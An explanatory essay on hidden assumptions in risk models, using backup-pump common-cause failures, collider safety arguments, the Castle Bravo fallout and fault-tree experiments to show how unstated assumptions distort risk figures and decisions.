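# Hidden assumptions in risk models: how they distort decisions and affect trust, and how to find and review them

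## What assumptions are and where they enter a risk decision

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Engineers, regulators and planners use it for nuclear plants, oil platforms, flood defences and much else. Assessors can't examine everything, so they take some things as given, and these are the assessment's assumptions. They state some of them in the written report and give reasons, but others don't appear there, even though the result would change if they were false.

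A plant needs cooling water at all times. If the main pump stops, either of two backup pumps can replace it. An engineer looks up how often a pump of that type fails to start, calculates how often both would fail, and reports a very small number. The number depends on the engineer's unwritten belief that the two pumps will not fail together for a shared reason, such as a flood in the room where both stand or a mistake by the technician who services both. If the belief is wrong, the true risk may be many times the reported one.

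The engineer's calculation is a risk model, a set of rules or equations that turns inputs (here, a pump's failure rate) into an estimate of how likely or how bad a harm is. A risk model is usually part of a quantitative risk assessment, also called a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts put numbers on likelihood and consequences. In its glossary of reactor risk terms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sums up the task in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what might its consequences be?

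A stakeholder is anyone who decides on a risk, pays for it, bears it or is otherwise affected by it, including the plant's managers, its insurers, its night-shift workers and the families who live nearby. Few of them can check the pump calculation, so they have to decide whether to trust it, that is, to rely on it. Trustworthiness is whether the calculation and the people behind it deserve that trust. Neighbours may trust the calculation's small number for years even though both pumps sit in a room that floods. They may also distrust a sound assessment because an earlier one misled them.

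### Probability and background knowledge

A plant with two backup pumps has probably never lost both, so the engineer can't get the probability of losing both directly from a count of past failures. For such rare accidents, a probability usually expresses somebody's degree of belief. According to the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 is as uncertain about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red.

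A degree of belief can have good or bad grounds, so Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, write the probability of an event A as P(A|K), "the probability of A given K". K is the background knowledge: the data, models, beliefs and assumptions on which the probability is conditional. They point out that P(A|K₁) can equal P(A|K₂) even when K₁ and K₂ are vastly different. For example, two analysts may both report one chance in ten thousand when only the first has reliable models, plenty of relevant data and experts who agree. The second has a doubtful model, almost no data and experts who disagree, and has filled the gaps with strong assumptions. The weaker the knowledge, the more an analyst has to assume to get a number, and the number does not show how much was assumed.

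This matters more when someone other than the analyst makes the decision, because that person may not be aware of the background knowledge (K) behind the estimate. Flage and colleagues observe that analysts usually hand their assessments to politicians, managers or others who took no part in them. They therefore argue that analysts should pass on both the measure of uncertainty and K. One of the formats that Aven and colleagues list for describing risk, the triplet (C′, Q, K), includes both. C′ stands for the consequences that the analyst has specified, Q for a measure of uncertainty about them (typically probability), and K for the background knowledge, including a judgement of how strong it is.

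Readers of a risk report commonly get Q and only part of K. One documented case is the long-standing guideline for environmental risk assessment in the Norwegian oil industry. According to *Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019), a review of that guideline, it treats risk as probability combined with severity and leaves knowledge out of the risk description. Analysts who follow it must lean towards caution when they simplify and must document their reasons, but they get no guidance on judging the bias or uncertainty of their assumptions. This is only one guideline and may not represent the field. In *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) searched a published study of flood risk in Bergen, Norway, for assumptions. They marked the relevant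 passages, rewrote each as a plain statement, merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant ones, which left 23. One was that data from 2015 to 2018 are suitable for analysing future floods. This kind of search can find only assumptions that left some trace in the text.

The notation also makes clear what it takes to bring an assumption into the open. Suppose an analyst assumes that a quantity X has the value x₀, for instance that oil drifts through icy water at the speed it would have in open water. The 2019 review expresses the resulting risk figure as

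R(x₀) = b · E[Y | X = x₀, K]

Here Y measures the harm (say, the number of spills a year that do a given amount of damage), E is the expected value, b is a scaling constant, and K is the knowledge that remains when this one assumption is removed. A hidden assumption is one that is still part of K. Writing "X = x₀" in the formula states the assumption separately from K, so a reader can dispute it.

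In principle the analyst could do without the assumption altogether, by averaging over every value that X might take and weighting each by its probability:

E[Y | K] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, K] dF(x)

F is the probability distribution of X, and specifying it typically requires further assumptions. Eisinger and colleagues add that the method soon becomes infeasible for the large number of assumptions in an ordinary assessment. An analyst can choose which assumptions to make explicit and which to average over, but some will always remain in K.

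### What counts as an assumption

Risk analysts do not agree on what counts as an assumption. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues present several definitions in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*. The broadest, from a dictionary, is a fact or statement that somebody takes for granted. Berner and Flage (2016) proposed a narrower definition for risk assessment, in which assumptions are conditions or inputs that the analyst fixes while acknowledging or knowing that they may "deviate to a greater or lesser extent in reality". Suter and colleagues (2007) distinguished assumptions from defaults, which are numerical values or forms of equation that an assessor takes from guidance or standard practice when good data are missing. In their definition, an assumption serves the same purpose as a default, but the assessor derives it for the particular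 case and so has to justify it individually.

These definitions would produce different lists of assumptions. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues note that the definition from Suter and colleagues covers only quantitative assumptions, while Berner and Flage's also allows qualitative ones. Under Suter's definition, "everyone will follow the emergency plan" becomes an assumption only when someone expresses it as a number. The definition also excludes a value copied from a handbook, which counts as a default. A reviewer who asked only for "assumptions" in this sense could miss both.

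The deeper disagreement is over whether the analyst must know that the assumption might be false. Berner and Flage require this. The NRC's *Assumptions (for IPEs, IPEEs, and PRAs)* page has nearly the opposite emphasis, defining assumptions as the parts of a mathematical model that "the analyst expects will hold true" over the range of solutions that matter for the decision. The NRC's longer glossary for reactor risk calls an assumption "a decision or judgment" made while developing a model. The pump engineer who never thought about a shared flood has not acknowledged or decided anything about it. The engineer's belief that the pumps fail separately is therefore not an assumption under Berner and Flage's wording, and it is one under the NRC's wordings only if a person can expect or judge something without noticing.

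The narrow wording suits Berner and Flage's purpose. They wanted a scheme for deciding how to treat uncertain assumptions, and an analyst can only treat assumptions she has noticed. As a general definition, it leaves out the cases that do the most damage, and Flage has since worked with wider definitions. The Bergen study, which he co-wrote, defines assumptions as assertions that people take for granted. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) includes assumptions that no one has formulated. It separates explicit assumptions, which analysts need in order to compute a risk figure (how many people a hazard reaches, how reliable a safety system is, how the exposed system responds), from tacit ones, which can be part of a probability judgement even when the analyst has stated no assumptions. Its example of a tacit assumption is a belief about how the system works,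 which is the kind of assumption the pump engineer has.

The most useful distinction for reviewing a risk figure follows theirs and depends on what is documented. An explicit assumption is one that the analyst takes as given and states in the documentation. An implicit assumption, also called hidden or tacit, is one that the result depends on but that is left out of the documentation, whether or not the author is aware of it. This includes both the engineer who never thought of the flood and the one who thought of it but judged it too unlikely to mention. In either case, the reader has what Langdalen (2020), in *Contributions to risk management*, describes as incomplete background knowledge. Langdalen argues that this makes it harder to balance protection against an organisation's other goals.

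### Where assumptions sit and which way they lean

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into completeness, model and parameter uncertainty. This gives three places to look for assumptions: the scope of the analysis, the structure of the model and the values of its parameters. An oil company's analysts make an assumption about scope when they treat their list of events that could start a spill as complete. They make one about structure when they assume that two pumps fail independently, because this determines how the model combines the pumps' failure rates. They make one about a parameter value when they assume that a relief well will take at most 100 days to drill.

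Two other kinds of assumption could go under those headings but are easier to find when listed separately. The first concerns human behaviour, such as the assumption that everyone in an accident will follow the emergency plan, which Bani-Mustafa and colleagues describe as hard to quantify. The second concerns which outcome to measure. Offshore analysts may report the expected number of deaths per year or per 100 million hours of exposure. If a company halves the crew on a platform and each remaining worker faces the same danger for the same hours, the yearly figure falls by half and the hourly figure stays the same. Analysts who choose the yearly figure have assumed that total deaths are what matters, but they may present it in the report as only a choice of units.

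Assumptions also differ in the direction of their likely error. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues call an assumption optimistic if peers judge that it understates the risk, conservative if they judge that it overstates the risk, and best judgement if they regard it as realistic. Treating pumps in a shared room as independent would be optimistic. Using a failure rate from the plant's own good maintenance records would be best judgement. The 2019 review's example of a conservative assumption is that the planned emergency response to an oil spill will have no effect. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues started from an industry classification with a separate class for approximations, which analysts make to keep a model simple. They dropped that class because an approximation can be optimistic, conservative or best judgement.

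They also remark that optimistic assumptions are rare in risk assessment, which may be true of the assumptions that peers have seen and judged. Hidden assumptions have had no such review. Some assumptions can also fail in only one direction. If the list of initiating events is incomplete, the missing events can only add to the risk, so the 2019 review allows no favourable deviation from the assumption that the list is complete.

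A conservative assumption does little harm when the decision is whether a risk lies below a fixed limit, because the true risk should be lower than the estimate. But it can mislead when the decision compares risks. If an analyst has been more cautious about one design than another, the first can look riskier when it is actually safer, and Bani-Mustafa and colleagues warn that the decision maker may then choose wrongly. A reader who does not know how much caution went into each figure cannot correct for the difference.

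### Unknown sequences, ignored sequences and unrealistic assumptions

An accident is normally a sequence of events, and a risk model contains only the sequences that somebody put into it. *Risk assessment assumptions* (Beard, 2004) distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. There may be possible sequences that nobody knows about. People may know about other sequences but effectively ignore them. Analysts may also have made unrealistic assumptions about the sequences they did consider.

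All three can happen in the pump room. A new lubricant might react with the seals of both pumps in a way no one has yet observed, which would be an unknown sequence. The engineers might know that the river floods but leave floods out because another department deals with them. Or they might include the flood and assume that an operator will reach the room and close the watertight door within five minutes, at night and in a storm.

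These problems need different remedies. A critic can at least examine an unrealistic assumption about a sequence that is in the model. An ignored sequence needs only candour, because somebody in the organisation already knows of it and could write it down. Nobody can write down an unknown sequence, so the most an analyst can do is state the assumption that the list is complete and say how far she believes it. Beard (2003), in *We Don't Know What We Don't Know*, drew practical advice from the difference between unknown and ignored sequences: question assumptions, make a deliberate effort to be creative, be open and explicit, look at the case from several points of view and with several models, and err on the side of caution. Creativity and a second model may turn up a sequence that nobody had thought of. Openness deals with the ignored ones, and it has to come from inside the organisation,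 because a reader of the finished report cannot tell whether the analysts left a sequence out on purpose or never thought of it.

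## How an unstated assumption changes a calculated risk

Suppose that each of the two backup pumps fails on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the engineer's very small number.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood in the room. Shared causes then stop both pumps on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands. Each pump fails from separate causes on 0.0095 of demands, so both fail by coincidence on 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. The total is about 0.00059, nearly six times the engineer's figure, and shared causes account for about 85% of it. A technician who tested the pumps one at a time would not see the difference, because each pump would still fail 1 time in 100.

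Whether this matters for the decision depends on the limit. Say the regulator accepts at most 0.0002. The design passes easily at 0.0001 and fails by a factor of three at 0.00059. An engineer who is unsure which figure applies can give a probability q to the 5% dependence and average the two:

(1 − q) × 0.0001 + q × 0.00059

The result stays below 0.0002 only if q is below about 0.20, so the design passes only for someone at least 80% sure that the pumps have no such dependence. Readers of the original calculation would not learn that it required this confidence. The strength of the dependence also matters. Even if some dependence is certain, the design passes as long as shared causes make up no more than about 1% of failures.

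Nuclear analysts call this problem common-cause failure. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), prepared for the NRC, gives general figures for a pair of redundant components, based on data from US plants. A shared cause stopped both components in 2% of failure events from 1997 to 2015, compared with 4% from 1991 to 2005. These percentages count an event that stops both pumps once, so they must be converted to shares of each pump's failures before being compared with the 5% above. Out of 100 events at the newer rate, 98 stop one pump and 2 stop both. Each pump therefore fails 51 times on average, and 2 of those failures, about 4%, are shared. The older rate gives about 8%, so 5% is an ordinary value for such equipment.

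Shared failures are much rarer in some equipment. For motor-driven pumps that normally run, the 2006–2020 records that Ma and Kvarfordt used contain about 84 independent failures to start and no shared ones. They still estimate that 0.4% of events are shared, because their method starts from the general figure and lowers it based on the data. Even a record with no shared failures therefore doesn't support the pump engineer's assumption of zero dependence.

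The same assumption also distorts estimates of how much an improvement would help. By the engineer's method, a third pump would cut the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. If every shared cause stops all three pumps, the real figure falls only from 0.00059 to 0.0005. That is a little too pessimistic, since some shared causes will leave one pump working. Ma and Kvarfordt put the chance of losing all three components in a group of three to a shared cause at 0.005, a quarter of their figure for losing both components in a pair. Even so, the improvement would be far less than hundredfold.

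*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bank of England's review of the 2008 financial crisis attributed the crisis partly to misplaced trust in sophisticated risk models that neglected extreme events and the dependence of one risk on another.

### When the argument may be wrong

The pump calculation is a special case of a simple result in probability theory. Let X be the harm, and let A be the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

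P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Analysts usually report risk as P(X|A), the chance of harm if their argument holds. The person deciding needs P(X), the overall chance of harm. For the pumps, A is the claim that they fail independently, P(X|A) is 0.0001, and P(X|not A) is 0.00059.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this formula to argue that very small risk estimates deserve special suspicion. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a careful reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The product P(X|not A) P(not A) is then one in a million, so the reader should believe the risk is about a thousand times the reported one. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility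 that the argument is flawed.

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. Adding one in a hundred thousand raises a 10% risk only to 10.001%, but it doubles a 0.001% risk. Ord and colleagues also limit the argument to very high stakes, because an extra one-in-a-million chance is worth investigating when the outcome is a billion deaths but not when it is a house fire.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess at how often serious arguments fail, though one in ten thousand would not be an obvious mistake. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but according to a statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They regard this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Retractions are still only a loose guide, because some are for misconduct,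 physics may have a lower error rate than medicine (as they admit), and a safety report on a frightening risk probably gets more checking than the average paper.

Ord and colleagues used particle physics as their test case. Some people feared that accelerators might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, drawing on evidence that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which they say would easily outweigh the estimated risk. That follows only if the chance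 of disaster, given an error, is above roughly one in 1.5 million.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports one half of the case, that P(not A) is not negligible, because it shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. It supports the other half much less, because an unsound argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Here the flawed argument's conclusion still looked true, and the corrected bound was lower than the original.

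### Is P(X|not A) just a guess?

One objection is that the formula replaces a calculated number with an invented one. The thousandfold increase above depends on the reader's choice of one in a thousand for P(X|not A). With one in a million, the total is about two in a billion, double the reported figure. With one in a billion, the total barely changes. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use.

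They respond by turning the calculation around. The formula implies that

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) P(not A)

so one can ask how small P(X|not A) would have to be for a risk to be acceptable, and then whether anyone has given a reason to think it that small. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, they supposed for illustration that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the product on the right has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has one chance in ten thousand of being seriously flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so without a substantive argument. The 20% threshold for the pumps works in the same way: it tells the engineer what she has to believe without telling her whether to believe it.

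*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, defends the use of rough and contested probabilities more generally. It argues that risk management can't avoid them, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, somebody has to choose using whatever evidence is available.

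That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore P(X|not A) because it is uncertain, but not to a physicist who thinks the value is tiny. If an argument for safety fails, it is natural to fall back on what one would have believed without it. For the pumps, that belief can draw on decades of plant records, but for strangelets it rests only on a general view of how likely an unprecedented experiment is to destroy the planet. Reasonable people can differ about that likelihood by many orders of magnitude, and they disagree more about it than about the formula. Ord and colleagues see part of the difficulty when they discuss dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove harmless. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could end the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it.

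They answer two further objections more easily. The first is that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. In general it could, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and can rise a great deal. Likewise, the chance of losing both pumps can fall by at most 0.0001 from the engineer's figure, but could rise to 0.01 if every failure had a shared cause. The second objection is that their own argument may be flawed. They suppose a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should then take reported figures at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million, because there is a 10% chance that the argument holds and the estimate should be a thousand times larger.

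*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who calls a prediction of low risk "meaningless" when the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater. "Meaningless" is too harsh, since such a number does indicate how strong the conclusion would be if the physics were right. But it is not credible as an estimate of P(X), because nobody can be that sure of a chain of human reasoning.

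A second argument for the same conclusion helps. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. In it, Giddings and Mangano argued that any such black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would then know from those already made by cosmic rays that they are harmless. If both claims failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly. But the one-in-a-million figure depends on the flaws being independent, as in the pump room example, and two arguments that rest on the same piece of theory can fail together.

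### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues sort flaws by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because a contractor's software used imperial units while NASA's used metric ones. Ord and colleagues' main example of a bad model comes from Castle Bravo, the largest US nuclear test, carried out on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

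Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test as 4 to 8 megatons. *66 years ago*, a short account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15. According to the usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and assumed that the lithium-7 was nearly inert. In fact, fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing tritium, which fuels further fusion.

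The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. Both work at Los Alamos, where modern computer codes show that lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. Colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ran their own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick agree that weapon designers treated lithium-7 very crudely in the early 1950s, and that the known size of the tritium reaction grew more than sixfold between March and July 1954, which makes the old explanation tempting. But a model can contain a bad assumption and make a bad prediction for some other reason. Correcting the assumption and rerunning the model tests whether it caused the error, and in this case the result barely changed. Bates and Chadwick suspect the equations describing how the materials behaved under extreme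 conditions, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The planning for the test did have a well-documented and fatal gap, but it concerned the fallout. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had allowed for a yield of up to about 15 megatons, and that the task force based its protection of people on upper limits. But the planners left out debris from the top of the mushroom cloud. Some of them thought it would stay trapped in the stratosphere. The task force did not take that as established, but reckoned that even debris falling freely from that height would need more than 12 hours to reach the ground, and would by then be scattered and much less radioactive. A 10.4-megaton test in 1952 seemed to support them, because scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris afterwards. One of those scientists had reported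 possible fallout from the upper cloud, but the planners considered the matter academic, so in Beard's terms this was an ignored sequence rather than an unknown one.

The planners were cautious about everything else. They counted fallout for 12 hours, although experience suggested 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometres, when earlier studies had stopped at 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of the accepted 10. With these margins, they calculated that the inhabited atolls would be safe. But they had modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide reaching up to the stratosphere, and the real cloud spread out above it to a width of about 100 miles. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have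 hit the atolls even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud not much smaller.

### Why better numbers don't repair an omission

Each of the three safety margins enlarged only the predicted fallout from the part of the cloud that was in the model. The same problem arises whenever a model omits a scenario, whatever the reason. If the included scenarios have a combined probability p, and the omitted ones add a further probability m, the true risk is p + m. Refining the estimate of p cannot bring the true risk below m.

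In a variation of the earlier pump example, a flood disables both pumps on 1 demand in 2,000. The engineer leaves floods out of the calculation and recommends buying better pumps.

| Each pump's own failure rate | Reported risk of losing both | Risk with the flood included | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| 1 in 200 | 0.000025 | 0.000525 | 21 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 | about 500 times |

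The better pumps reduce the plant's true risk by about a sixth at most, but they reduce the calculated risk by a factor of a hundred. The more the plant spends on them, the further the reported figure gets from the true one. No amount of spending on pumps will bring the design under the regulator's limit of 0.0002, though a watertight door might.

The same holds for research that narrows the uncertainty in p. Ten more years of pump tests could pin down the failure rate to several decimal places without changing the risk from the flood. This is also why Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates are not enough when the stakes are high. An analyst can choose a pessimistic value for a quantity in the model, but not for a scenario the model omits. A conservative figure for p may be large enough to cover m as well, but only by luck.

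### How caution can reverse a ranking

A small numerical example illustrates the warning from Bani-Mustafa and colleagues about uneven caution. A utility is choosing between two cooling systems. Design B is familiar, so its analysts use realistic values throughout, and they report a risk of 0.0002. Design A is new, and nobody has good data on how quickly operators could isolate a leak in it. Its analysts assume that operators never isolate the leak and report a risk of 0.0003, so the utility picks B.

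If the operators would stop most leaks, the realistic figure for A might be 70% lower, or 0.00009. In that case, the utility has chosen the design with more than twice the risk because A's analysts made a cautious assumption about the operators.

Suppose A's true risk is a fraction d below its reported value, and B's reported value is accurate. If A's reported risk is higher than B's by a factor of less than 1/(1 − d), A looks riskier but is safer. This factor is about 1.4 for d = 30%, 3.3 for 70%, and 10 for 90%. These values of d are realistic. When Bani-Mustafa and colleagues asked experts about conservative assumptions in a flooding study of a nuclear plant, the experts thought the true values were 30% to 90% below the assumed ones. Those percentages apply to single inputs, and the error in the final risk will be smaller if the input affects only some of the accident scenarios. But errors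 compound when the model multiplies several cautious inputs together. If three inputs are each double their true values, the result is eight times too high.

Overstating both designs' risks by the same proportion would not change their ranking, but there is reason to expect the proportions to differ. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues attribute conservative assumptions to a lack of knowledge or to deliberate simplification, and analysts usually know less about a new design than about an old one. Analysts will therefore tend to make more conservative assumptions about the new design, and a decision maker who compares the totals will tend to favour the old one, even when it is more dangerous.

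The utility therefore cannot rank the designs using only figures that analysts produced for comparison with a limit. It needs a second calculation for A, with a best estimate of how often the operators would stop a leak.

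## Why model builders overlook their own assumptions

The analysts who compared the two cooling systems knew they had made an assumption about the operators, because they had to choose a value for it. The pump engineer never chose anything. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) divides an analyst's choice into four steps: noticing that something calls for a choice, listing the options, picking one or more of them, and checking the result. An analyst who makes an implicit assumption, as the pump engineer did, skips the first step.

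An engineer who never asks whether one event could stop both pumps can't take the other three steps, because she has no options to list and nothing to check. But the four steps don't account for the engineer who judged the flood too unlikely to mention, because she went through all of them and then wrote nothing down.

Analysts also take on assumptions through choices they make knowingly. Kloprogge and colleagues observe that an explicit assumption often implies further implicit ones. They asked experts to review a Dutch forecast of how the growing season will change. The forecast used a global climate model, and the experts counted the assumptions inherited from that model's builders among the forecast's weak links.

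### Joins between models

Many assessments use several models in a row, each taking its inputs from the one before. Suppose the pump engineer does think of floods and asks a colleague to estimate them. A weather model gives daily rainfall, but the drainage model needs hourly rainfall. If the colleague spreads 48 millimetres evenly over the day, the drains have to carry 2 millimetres an hour and the pump room stays dry. If all of it falls in one hour, they have to carry 48 millimetres in that hour. The colleague made the assumption about how rain falls within a day while connecting the two models, perhaps in one line of a spreadsheet. It isn't part of either model, so it won't appear in their documentation.

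Kloprogge and colleagues describe the same problem in the Dutch National Environmental Outlook, a forecast that informs the government's environmental plan about every four years. Its analysts run a chain of computer models and must make many assumptions because one model's output often doesn't match the input the next one takes. The researchers reconstructed the calculations behind two of the forecast's hundreds of indicators and listed 23 assumptions for one and 24 for the other.

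Analysts sometimes overlook an assumption because their software makes it for them. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) give an example from ammonia leaks in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The rate at which ammonia escapes or evaporates can vary a lot over time, but a model of how the gas spreads may not accept a varying rate. Analysts then have to choose whether to enter the average, the maximum, the minimum or a corrected average. Some of the programs in the study make this choice automatically, so the user has no reason to notice it.

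### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. College students were given a tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

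Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions with three branches missing. Everyone's instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. A student who allowed for the missing causes would have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* how much of that share students moved, and how much professional mechanics moved in a repeat of the study.

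| Group | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the removed causes' share to the causes still listed. Without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches removed also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving out causes can therefore make the remaining ones look more important and the whole problem look less likely.

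The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the mechanics did somewhat better. With the same three branches missing, they moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with about 16% for the students. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the cut one, and the mechanics still misplaced more than half of the share.

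The mechanics who didn't see the ignition branch almost certainly knew about ignition faults, since mechanics who did see it blamed ignition for a quarter of all failures. People can know about a cause and still not think of it when it isn't listed.

The participants judged a tree that somebody else had drawn, so the experiment is better evidence about reviewers than about builders. It still bears on the fourth of Kloprogge's steps, because a builder who checks her own tree looks at a diagram with the same gaps, and she is the person who failed to think of the missing branches.

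Slovic and colleagues also list common ways in which experts miss a path to disaster, including the pump engineer's mistake. For example, the designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama meant the reactor's five emergency core cooling systems to be independent, but the electrical cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five cooling systems.

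### Why people miss the missing branches

Psychologists disagree about what causes the fault-tree result. One explanation is availability. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a diagram brings some causes to mind and not others. Another is ambiguity, since a student might reasonably file an ignition fault that is missing from the tree under "battery". A third is that students might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear. They could trace none of the error to trust in the tree.

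Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. On the car tree, equal shares would give "all other problems" one in seven (14%) with all the branches present and one in four (25%) with three missing. The correct answers for the cut trees were between 44% and 61%, but all three groups stayed below 25%. That fits the theory, though availability would also have kept the figures too low.

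Fox and Clemen therefore rely on five studies of their own, which found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker the more people knew about the subject. Leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. Fox and Clemen conclude that the older explanations can't fully account for the bias.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments from 2003 on a new sample of 603 Americans. One version of a question asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Another asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The wording changed people's estimates in most scenarios, but less than in the original experiments. They found no consistent effect in one scenario, or when people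 had to choose between two options instead of stating a probability.

The mechanisms can operate together, but adding a missing branch would fix only the availability problem. If people also start from equal shares, even a complete tree will give different numbers depending on how the analyst groups the causes, and few analysts would think of that grouping as an assumption. For example, splitting "ignition" into three branches would tend to raise its total.

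Slovic and colleagues link such errors to overconfidence, which they say arises largely because people don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are. They cite a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries.

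### Seven assessments of one ammonia plant

Lauridsen and colleagues describe a European project called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams of professionals from six countries built their own risk models to assess the same ammonia plant between 1998 and 2001. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places for ships and trucks to unload. The teams worked from the same documents, made one joint visit, and shared the answers to their questions.

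All seven teams analysed a common list of eleven accidents, in addition to those each team identified for itself. One team used no probabilities and instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong. The other six estimated frequencies, and their estimates for the same accident sometimes differed greatly. For a break or disconnection at the truck unloading arm, they ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 7 million years.

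The coordinators went through the analyses to find the assumptions behind the differences. For one ten-inch pipe, some teams had considered 10 metres and others up to 900. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use, which alone changes the frequency by a factor of more than 400. Some teams left out valves and flanges, and some adjusted for corrosion and vibration. Teams also took different failure rates from the same data source.

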